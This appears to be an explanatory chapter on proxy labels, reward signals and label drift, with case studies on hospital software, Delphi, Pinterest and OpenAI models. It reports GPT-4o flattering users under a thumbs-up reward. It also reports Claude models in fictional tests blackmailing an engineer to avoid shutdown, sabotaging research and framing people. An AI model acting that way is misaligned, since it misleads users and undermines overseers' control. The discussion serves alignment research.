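In the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance which rule was correct or knew which labels they had altered. When a system is in use, someone has to notice that its labels no longer match the intended concept and then work out why.

### Health-care costs in place of health

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. This help is expensive, so they use commercial software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

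The intended concept was a patient's need for care, but the label was the patient's total medical cost for a year. The software learned to predict this cost from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and doctors considered the other patients in the top 45%.

The software predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so a test on held-out patients would not have revealed a problem. The researchers found a gap in health when they compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia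 than White patients with the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably for several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients.

The cost labels came from records rather than human judgement, so label drift can't explain the result. The labels were accurate and the software predicted them well, but because cost was only a proxy for illness, the software still passed over people who were sicker than those it selected.

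To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used no new label, so these figures do not measure the effect of fixing the software, although people often quote them that way.

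In a separate experiment, the researchers did change the label. They trained three new predictors on the same hospital's data and looked at the 3% of patients whom each one scored highest:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
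| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The three predictors had similar accuracy by the usual measures, so a developer comparing them would have had little reason to expect this difference.

Doctors' review of the scores did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Enrolling the same number of patients by predicted illness would have given 29.2%.

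The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In a calculation on existing records, a new label that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the study came out, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working towards a version for release, so there are no enrolment figures from after the change.

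The new label is also a proxy, because a condition enters the record only after somebody diagnoses it. People who rarely see a doctor may therefore still look healthier than they are. Hospitals also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, and measuring illness better does not test that assumption.

Amsterdam had trouble with a label that did come from people's judgements. The city built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the model was meant to replicate the first check by staff, who pass doubtful applications to investigators with the power to demand bank statements and visit homes. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register records that the city trained it on historical data, using 15 pieces of information about each application. Tests showed bias and the city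 revised the model, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city abandoned the system. The pilot's outcome would fit either of two explanations, that the model copied the habits of the staff or that the new applications differed from the old ones.

### Crowd verdicts on everyday acts

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a program that gave a moral verdict on any act that a member of the public typed in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million verdicts from paid online workers about everyday situations, as described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Helping a friend is judged good, for example, but helping a friend spread fake news is judged bad.

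The researchers wanted Delphi to learn how people judge such acts, and each label was one worker's verdict. But many visitors treated Delphi as an authority on what is right. How people judge an act and what is right are different concepts even if the labels contain no mistakes, and the difference was larger here because the workers were mostly educated, white and American.

Delphi's answers matched the workers' verdicts on 92.8% of held-out items, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the period. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later assessment by Delphi's researchers, found that Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of its training examples. Most held-out items must therefore have followed patterns that a small sample already contained.

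The public soon gave Delphi situations that nobody had thought to include. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that when users varied the amount a parent spends on Christmas presents, Delphi called $15 reasonable, $15,000 okay and $15 billion wasteful, but also accepted $15 million. Other users got it to approve of racism, sexism and genocide. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi considered "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable.

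These failures have different causes. Any of the workers would have rejected genocide, but the training data contained few questions that set mass killing against some benefit, so Delphi extended good labels wrongly. Some of its prejudices may instead have come from the workers themselves. People may have no settled judgement about robots and cyborgs that Delphi could have got wrong.

The failures are also compatible with the 92.8% accuracy. Visitors had sent over four million queries by the time of the 2021 paper's later version. Even if all of these had resembled the held-out items, an error rate of 7.2% would have produced nearly 290,000 wrong answers. Visitors were looking for bad answers and shared the most absurd ones, so nobody can estimate Delphi's error rate from what circulated on social media.

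In a more systematic test, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people into about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of them, but with only 0.2% when the wording said that people *should* have the right. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned people's ideals as well as their prejudices. Alternatively, Delphi may sometimes have treated the first wording as a factual claim, in which case a "no" might accurately describe how some governments behave. There was a similar kind of gap between asking people about facts and asking them about rules.

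The website carried a disclaimer within days, and visitors soon had to accept terms of use. The researchers then collected crowdworkers' verdicts on website queries that Delphi had got wrong, and retrained it. Disagreement with the rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7% in the first wording and from 0.2% to 0.1% in the second. They also built a version that breaks a query into parts, adds written rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the most consistent set of verdicts. Delphi also said it was normal to eat with the left hand in India, where people consider it unclean, and more labels from American judges are unlikely to correct that.

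### Thumbs-up ratings and flattery

In the next case, the judges were users. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI wanted its models to learn the concept of a good answer, meaning one that is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published principles. It trains them by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, each a proxy for part of that concept. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a model update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes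 prefer to hear that they are right.

A person who asks whether to quit a job can rate the answer straight away but won't know for months whether it was good advice. The rating accurately records how the person felt about the reply, just as cost accurately recorded spending. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The problem cannot be attributed to the ratings alone, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in newer data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. The company gave no figures for the separate effects. The episode resembles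 the over-optimisation that researchers had produced with reward models, but without a curve relating the weight on the ratings to the model's behaviour, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much weight would have been safe.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, direct comparisons between replies, and usage. Because the model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-up, its sycophancy could have helped it do well in the trial that should have caught the problem. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed these doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

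The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use had led the company to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. In effect, it decided to give more weight to judgements that its testers could not yet turn into a definition.

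### A reward that favoured goblins

A year later OpenAI described a less serious fault that was much easier to trace. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1.

ChatGPT's selectable personalities at the time included "Nerdy". The intended concept was a playful, enthusiastic style, and a reward signal scored replies for it during training. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times the rate elsewhere. OpenAI then compared replies to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2% of the data sets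 OpenAI checked.

This comparison doesn't prove that the reward favoured the words themselves. Replies that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. But reinforcement learning makes whatever appears in high-scoring replies more frequent, whether or not it caused the score.

The habit also spread to replies outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward had never applied. During training, mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI attributes this to reusing some of the model's own replies as examples for later training, which carried the rewarded habit into the general examples. It found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting.

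OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins. A similar problem would arise with ordinary labels if a company trained each new classifier partly on the old one's verdicts, because a mistake would persist after the company had corrected the judges who first made it.

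### Separating new content from new labels

On a large platform, the content, the written policy and the judges can all change in the same month. Pinterest, where people save and share images, has published an unusually detailed account of how it tries to tell these changes apart.

The intended concept is content that breaks a given policy. A platform can use reports from users as a stand-in, but users don't report everything, and people who went looking for forbidden content are unlikely to complain about finding it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily estimate of prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content. If C is the number of views an item received that day, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, prevalence is

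θ = ΣCY / ΣC.

An image with 10,000 views counts as much as a hundred images with 100 views each.

Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless items. Pinterest's existing classifiers therefore give each item a risk score, and riskier items have a higher chance p of entering the sample. The estimate corrects for this by dividing each item's contribution by p:

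estimated θ = Σ(CY/p) / Σ(C/p).

If two items have equal views but one is ten times as likely to be sampled, that item counts a tenth as much in the estimate. For three policies, sampling this way raised the share of violations in the sample by between 6 and 11 times. The risk score is never used as a label. If a classifier gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but stays the same on average. The method thus prevents changes in how often users complain, or in what the platform's classifiers catch, from causing a false trend.

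It can't remove errors in the labels, which a model judge assigns by reading each item alongside the policy. Suppose the true prevalence of violations is θ, and the judge catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless content. Measured prevalence is then rθ + f(1 − θ). With θ = 1%, r = 90% and f = 0.5%, the dashboard shows 1.4%. If an update to the judge raises f to 1%, that figure becomes 1.9%. Violations seem to have risen by more than a third, although nothing on the site has changed.

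Anyone who knows r and f can recover the true figure:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

Pinterest's papers describe this correction as optional. The company prefers to report the simpler figure and watch r and f for changes. It sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and regularly tests the model judge on a "gold set" labelled by policy experts. Watching f closely takes many labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a check of 1,000 harmless items would turn up about five false alarms, but chance could easily produce anything from two to nine. A small daily check could therefore easily miss a change large enough to distort the trend.

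The gold set has two separate uses, which Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) set out in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*. The company reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the set, where a change in the results points to a fault in the model or the software around it. It also tests the model on the newest items, where a drop suggests that content has appeared which the model handles badly. The combinations narrow down the cause:

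| What has changed | Accuracy on old gold items | Accuracy on the newest gold items |
|---|---|---|
| More violations of familiar kinds | Same | Same |
| Violations of a new kind | Same | Lower |
| The model or the surrounding software | Different | Probably different |
| The experts' own standards, under the same policy | Same | Probably lower |

The second and fourth rows look alike. If the experts have become stricter without noticing, as people did in the laboratory when clear cases became rare, they will label the newest items by the new standard. A model judge that still applies the old standard will appear to be failing on new content. We could distinguish the two cases by having the experts relabel old gold items without telling them which items are old, as when January's posts were relabelled in July.

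When the written policy changes, the experts relabel the existing gold set under the new version. Because the content is the same, differences between the old and new labels reflect the policy change, apart from a few slips and any drift in the experts' standards. The company then tests human reviewers and model judges against the new labels only. Dobi and colleagues also relabel older samples from time to time, so that a line on a chart doesn't jump just because a definition changed.

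The model judge's measured performance depends on the metric. Dobi and colleagues report that its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 score within about 0.5%. In Tian and colleagues' results on adult content, GPT-4.1 trailed a single non-expert reviewer by the same amounts on both measures. It wrongly flagged harmless items 20 percentage points more often than the reviewer did, but it also caught more violations, so their F1 scores were close on a gold set with similar numbers of violations and harmless items.

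When violations are rare, most of the content the judge labels is harmless, so false alarms matter far more. The false-alarm rate on ordinary content should be much lower than on the gold set, which deliberately includes many unusual cases, and Pinterest's live systems combine several judges. Even so, measured prevalence could rise on the day a platform replaced people with this model, and only the random checks on daily content can measure by how much.

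With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in weekly prevalence. That limit reflects only sampling error. Dobi and colleagues found that, for many policies, short-term swings came more from doubtful labels and changing topics, which a larger sample would not fix.

### How failures come to light

Across Pinterest's policies, the prevalence of violations was only weakly correlated with the number of user reports that reviewers had confirmed. This suggests that complaints are probably a poor guide to failures in AI systems generally. Users can easily notice some failures, such as frequent mentions of goblins or ChatGPT's flattery, which was in front of millions of people within hours. But no patient could have noticed the fault in the hospital software, because patients don't see each other's scores and medical records. Researchers found it because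 they had the software's inputs, its predictions and data on the patients' later health, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

The known cases prove that these failures occur in systems people rely on, but they can't be used to estimate how often, or whether bad proxies are more common than judges whose standards drift. The public would not learn of a similar fault in a system whose owner shares nothing, and no one writes a case study about a cost label that happened to work.

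Even a well-documented failure seldom has one identifiable cause. OpenAI ended the flattery by restoring the whole of the earlier GPT-4o, so it did not learn which change had mattered most. It also used several measures at once against the goblins. Both decisions were sensible ways to stop the behaviour quickly, but to find the causes, OpenAI would have had to train several versions of the model, each with one change left out. The hospital software is the clearest of these cases because the researchers and the manufacturer did something close to this. They kept the patients, the inputs and the training method the same and replaced only the label.

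## Tests of remedies

The makers of the hospital software could improve it by replacing its label, because the medical records already contained a better one. The company that runs the discussion site has no better record of which posts are harmful. It can check its judges with old posts and give them feedback, though feedback can make their standards drift the other way. After the judges have done their work, it can also help the learner choose among the rules that fit the labels, limit what it does with the scores, or supply reasons along with the verdicts.

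### Features that come apart

Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. Permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay accompanied it, so nobody had to say which of the three mattered. Then surgeons learned to replace a heart, and doctors moved to a definition based on the brain. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical police AI that has learned only the old definition and arrests heart-transplant surgeons.

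They call this kind of change model splintering, which happens when conditions change so much that previously valid concepts stop being valid. The response is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Stuart Armstrong, an AI-safety researcher and one of the paper's authors, has worked on the idea for years. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he says that some concepts have one obvious extension and others have several. A car painted a new colour is still a car, but the everyday idea of temperature can be extended to either the quantity that physicists measure or the feeling of being hot or cold.

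Armstrong wants a program to find the possible extensions of a category itself, then find out from people which one they meant. Suppose that every smiling face in the labelled photographs has a red bar under it, and every frowning face has a blue one. An ordinary classifier will probably learn the colour of the bar, which is the simpler rule. Armstrong's program also uses unlabelled photographs, some of which show a smile above a blue bar. It should find both rules and request a person's label for a photograph on which they disagree. That label determines which rule the program applies to all the others.

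Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, made a public test of a similar problem, using pictures of faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled pictures, the word always matches the expression. In the unlabelled ones it sometimes doesn't, and a program has to produce one rule for the word and another for the expression. If both rules read the word, the program scores 75%, getting every word right but only half the expressions, so only a higher score is evidence that it has learned to tell the expressions apart. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% when the word contradicted the face in a tenth of the unlabelled pictures. This is encouraging because contradictory cases are likely to be rare in practice.

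### One question about a coin

Aligned AI also tried its method on the game in which a trained program had run past the coin to the end of the level. As *CoinRun* describes, the program first trained in the usual way, with every coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and recorded what it saw, without receiving any reward. The method derived two candidate goals from these recordings: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at one typical picture for each goal and chose the coin. The program then practised for another 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of when it had earned the reward.

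| Program | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both candidate goals, with no human answer | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that the person chose | 71.70% |

Each figure comes from 50,000 levels, so the differences can't be due to chance. Unlike the ordinary program, the last one also turned back for coins it had passed, but it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The experiment didn't include a program trained with scattered coins from the start, so we can't tell how many of those misses were due to monsters and lava.

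Langosco and colleagues had already made the failure much rarer by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. This remedy is simpler if developers know in advance that the coin's position matters. Aligned AI's method doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require some levels in which the coin has moved.

The company kept the algorithm secret in 2023, so outsiders could not easily check the result. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the algorithm matches or beats existing methods on tests in which a misleading cue fits every training label.

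### Training rules to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) is the best-known published method of this kind. It trains one network with several "heads", which share most of the computation but each give their own answer. Every head has to match the labels. On unlabelled items, training also pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer does not help to guess another's. Requiring opposite answers would not work as well, because a rule and its exact reverse depend on the same feature. A person then labels the items on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most of them right.

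Lee and colleagues ran one test on photographs of birds. Every labelled waterbird was on a water background, and every labelled landbird was on a land background. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Their method scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained separately in the ordinary way. It also did better with four extra labels than two other methods did with 128.

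On images of possible tumours from a hospital that was absent from the labelled data, the method reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods. It did less well on portraits of celebrities, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55%. Another method reached 81.1% on the worst group when its developers could adjust it using pictures marked with the misleading feature, but only 40.6% when they couldn't. The new method is therefore most useful when nobody has identified the misleading feature. It roughly doubles the computation in each training step, and it needs unlabelled examples of the new kind of item.

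Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that the best mix of those unlabelled examples depends on the method. Lee's method works best when the true feature and the misleading one agree on half of the examples, while a rival method works best when they never agree. Accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points when the mix was wrong for the method.

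On the discussion site, for example, suppose polite threats are so rare that the rules "contains an insult" and "contains a threat" give the same answer on 95% of posts. Those rules are far from independent, so a method that looks for independent rules will tend to choose a stranger pair instead. The company could collect more polite threats to balance the mix, but only if it already knew about them.

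Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best network or pretraining lowered scores by up to 20 points, so inductive bias still affects the rules these methods find. Looking for more than two rules didn't help.

That last result is a problem for the company, since eight categories fit its five kinds of labelled post. Suppose the method finds "contains an insult" and "contains a threat, or insults a named person". These rules disagree on all three unlabelled kinds of post. The company asks its judges about a polite threat to a named person, they call it harmful, and the company adopts the second rule. But if the judges would also object to an insult that names nobody, the category they have in mind is "contains an insult or a threat", which neither head learned. The company would then have the wrong rule, even though its question distinguished between the two rules and the judges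 answered correctly.

Armstrong acknowledges a related difficulty in his AXRP interview. If you label pictures of two zeros "zero" and pictures of two ones "one", people see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. A program could use hundreds, including the left-hand curve of either zero. He argues that the unlabelled pictures show which features are worth separating, because only some of them ever vary independently. That seems right for the features that have done so already, but the company's classifier must also handle next year's posts.

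### Do current models already have the ability?

In 2026 Armstrong argued that language models still can't do this reliably. He divides the human ability into noticing that a situation is unfamiliar, picking out the concepts that bear on it, and weighing those concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks models are good at the weighing, which people do largely in words, but not at the other two.

Armstrong's example disguises an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes produces a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a man grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't really human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Anthropic's Fable 5 recognised the story but didn't suggest that the fellow might be a chicken. Armstrong concedes that his wording was misleading. Most people would probably also assume that the fellow was human,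 and Armstrong doesn't report trying the puzzle on people, so it is weak evidence of a gap between models and people.

He also claimed that fully autonomous cars do not exist, mainly because their software can't deal consistently with new situations. This is wrong as stated, since Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. Waymo has also found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in 2025 it recalled their software after some had driven past stopped school buses. The recall supports a weaker claim, that a system can be safer than people on average and still handle some situations badly.

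Armstrong admits that the record doesn't settle whether models will keep improving or need endless patching. Developers have fixed problems, but new ones have followed, which is consistent with both views.

One of Armstrong's critics objects that any AI capable of doing science could solve the problem for itself. If it found a level with the coin in a new place, it would see that its past rewards fit two goals, and it would try each or ask someone. Armstrong holds that theories about the world can be tested against the world, but that there is no equivalent test for values. This answers the suggestion that the AI could try each goal, but a capable AI could also think to ask. Whether it would act on the answer depends on what its training has made it pursue. Armstrong also accepts that an AI that got better at extending human values would get better at extending other concepts, so work on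 this remedy could make dangerous systems more capable.

### Declining to label a post

A remedy that takes less work is to let the classifier abstain, so that it returns "don't know" and passes the post to a person. It can abstain when a score is near the middle of the range, but this misses unfamiliar items that get extreme scores. For example, a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may give a white cat a very high score for "dog". Developers therefore also check how much an item differs from the training examples.

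They can also train several classifiers and abstain when the classifiers disagree. This can fail if the classifiers rely on the same misleading feature. In the bird experiment, two separately trained networks did so badly on the worst group that both had evidently relied on the background. Classifiers trained to rely on different features, as in Lee's method, should be more likely to disagree on the unusual cases.

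Once coded slang has spread to 40% of the site's posts, the classifier labels half of the slang posts and 96% of the others correctly, or just under 78% overall. If the company adds a check that holds back 90% of the slang posts and, by mistake, 5% of the rest, the classifier labels 6,100 of every 10,000 posts and gets about 5,670 of them right, or 93%. The other 3,900 go to the company's staff. When slang made up only 2% of posts, the same check would have held back 670, so the staff get the most extra work when the posts have changed most.

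No check for unfamiliar inputs catches everything, because it has to measure unfamiliarity by some set of features. Coded slang, for example, may consist entirely of ordinary words, so a check based on vocabulary could miss it.

### Taking a good reply instead of the best one

Abstaining helps when the company is sorting posts, but its reply program has a different problem. It searches for the lowest harm score, so it tends to find the classifier's mistakes. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes limiting the search with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary options instead of taking the one with the best score.

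*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact definition. Let P(x) be the probability of option x under some ordinary way of choosing, and let q be the fraction to keep. Find the lowest cut-off for which the options scoring above it have a total probability of at most q. Each option above the cut-off then gets the probability

P(x) / q.

Options exactly at the cut-off share whatever probability is left, in proportion to P(x), and the rest get none.

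Of the company's three kinds of draft, for example, soothing bad advice had the best score, though it made up 2% of drafts and its true acceptability was only 0.4. Careful answers (49% of drafts, true acceptability 0.9) came second and vague ones (49%, 0.6) third.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a careful answer | Chance of soothing bad advice | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
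| Top half | 96% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top tenth | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top fiftieth | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Here, keeping the top half removes all the vague answers and only doubles the chance of bad advice. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of drafts makes no reply more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so on average its replies do at most 1/q times as much harm as ordinary drafts. This holds however wrong the scores are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the approach as appealing because it can make a class of actions safe without anyone having to trust the individual actions in it.

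The same work says that quantilizers leave "a lot to be desired". One drawback is that someone has to choose q, and the table shows how much depends on the choice. The company could pick the top half only because we already knew how acceptable each kind of reply was. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when a system could adjust its own threshold as it goes. A quantilizer also gives up most of the benefit of searching, because a random pick from the top 1% of ordinary attempts won't solve a problem that people almost never solve.

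Repeating the procedure weakens its protection, so a company that followed the rule every month could still reach the result the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose the company repeatedly keeps the top half and retrains its drafting program on the published replies. The share of soothing bad advice doubles each time, from 4% to 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and by the sixth round the program publishes nothing else.

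Gao and colleagues' experiments with best-of-n selection provide some indirect evidence about real language models. Choosing the best of n drafts can't make any reply more than n times as likely, which is the same kind of limit with n in place of 1/q. Quality rose over a long range before it fell, so a moderate limit should keep most of the gain. But the experiments measured quality with a gold model, and a company without one would have trouble finding where quality starts to fall.

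### Reasons as well as verdicts

The company can also give the learner more information about each label, such as the judge's reason for it. Suppose a judge marks a post that insults a named person "harmful because it is aimed at somebody", and marks a post that contains an insult and a threat but names nobody "harmful because of the threat". These reasons identify one of the eight categories in the table, "contains a threat, or insults a named person". Without them, the learner would have needed labels for three more kinds of post to find that category.

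*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test by Anthropic on its Claude models. The researchers used fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal unethically, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples. The table gives each set's size in tokens (words or pieces of words).

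| Extra training examples | Size in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that reasons matter. In both, the researchers removed every example in which the model took the unethical option, so the behaviour was the same but the explanations differed. They produced the better explanations by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open and to respect rules, then deleting those instructions before training. The instructions may have changed the answers in other ways, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reasons.

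The last row is more relevant to the problem of new cases. In the advice examples, a person has the dilemma and the model only comments on it, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall in one such audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on dilemmas like those in the test is risky because it makes misaligned behaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

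Training on advice did little unless the researchers had a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The rewriting may have corrected poor verdicts as well as poor reasons, so this result shows that the quality of the answers matters, but not whether the verdicts or the reasons made the difference.

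They had also tried choosing the training examples with the reward model that Anthropic used at the time, but this worked worse than removing the bad behaviour. They think the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these dilemmas. If so, it is another model of human judgement that fails on unfamiliar cases.

Other experiments used ordinary-looking documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs as training material. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. But they gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", so what they learned had not fully carried over to how they answered for themselves.

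Anthropic has since used these methods on its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like the test's, almost never chose blackmail on it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the new methods. The two models differ in other ways too, so the methods may not explain the whole gap. Kutasov and colleagues write that their techniques are not enough on their own to make a model aligned. In the cases they measured, teaching reasons carried over further than giving examples alone, but it may still fail in many situations.

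The examples demonstrated how to respond and were not labels for a classifier, so the company might not see gains of the same size. It would also have to pay judges to write explanations, or have a model write them, as Anthropic did, and accept its mistakes. People who can't define a category also may not know why they put a post in it.

### Disputed items that people can't judge

Methods that find several rules and ask a person to choose between them depend most heavily on that person's answer, because a few labels decide how the classifier will treat everything else. If a judge answers wrongly 10% of the time, a company that uses one question to choose between two rules will adopt the wrong rule 10% of the time. A majority vote among five such judges reduces this to 0.9% if their mistakes are independent. But if all five believe the same invented study, they will vote for the wrong rule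 together. Lee's experiments with birds and tumours could not reveal this weakness, because the researchers already had correct labels for the disputed pictures.

In the diamond vault, the two candidate rules are "the diamond is there" and "a person would think that the diamond is there". They differ only when somebody has fooled the camera, and then the footage looks fine. People shown a typical picture for each rule, as in the coin experiment, would therefore see two identical pictures of a diamond. They could easily choose between the rules if they saw them in words, but someone would first have to find out which one a trained network had learned. Armstrong believes that a system with a good model of the world could easily find the rule about real diamonds, or real happiness, though he says he hasn't proved this. Even if he is right, people would still have to recognise that rule when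 the system offered it.

A classifier that abstains also relies on people judging correctly whenever it passes a post to a person. The company can avoid this by taking no action on the posts it holds back, but some harmful ones will then stay up. A quantilizer doesn't need anyone to judge individual replies. It relies on ordinary replies being mostly harmless, which is easier to check unless they contain mistakes that nobody has noticed.

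Training on reasons lets people judge principles instead of every case, which helps when the principles are clearer than the cases. The Claude experiments tested this training on blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, which nearly everyone condemns. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are unsettled, and he thinks asking for more feedback is enough only for the first kind. The software that imitates a newcomer's late father probably involves an unsettled preference. The company could collect a thousand verdicts on it, each with a careful reason, and learn much more about why its judges disagree, but it would still have to decide whether to allow the software.
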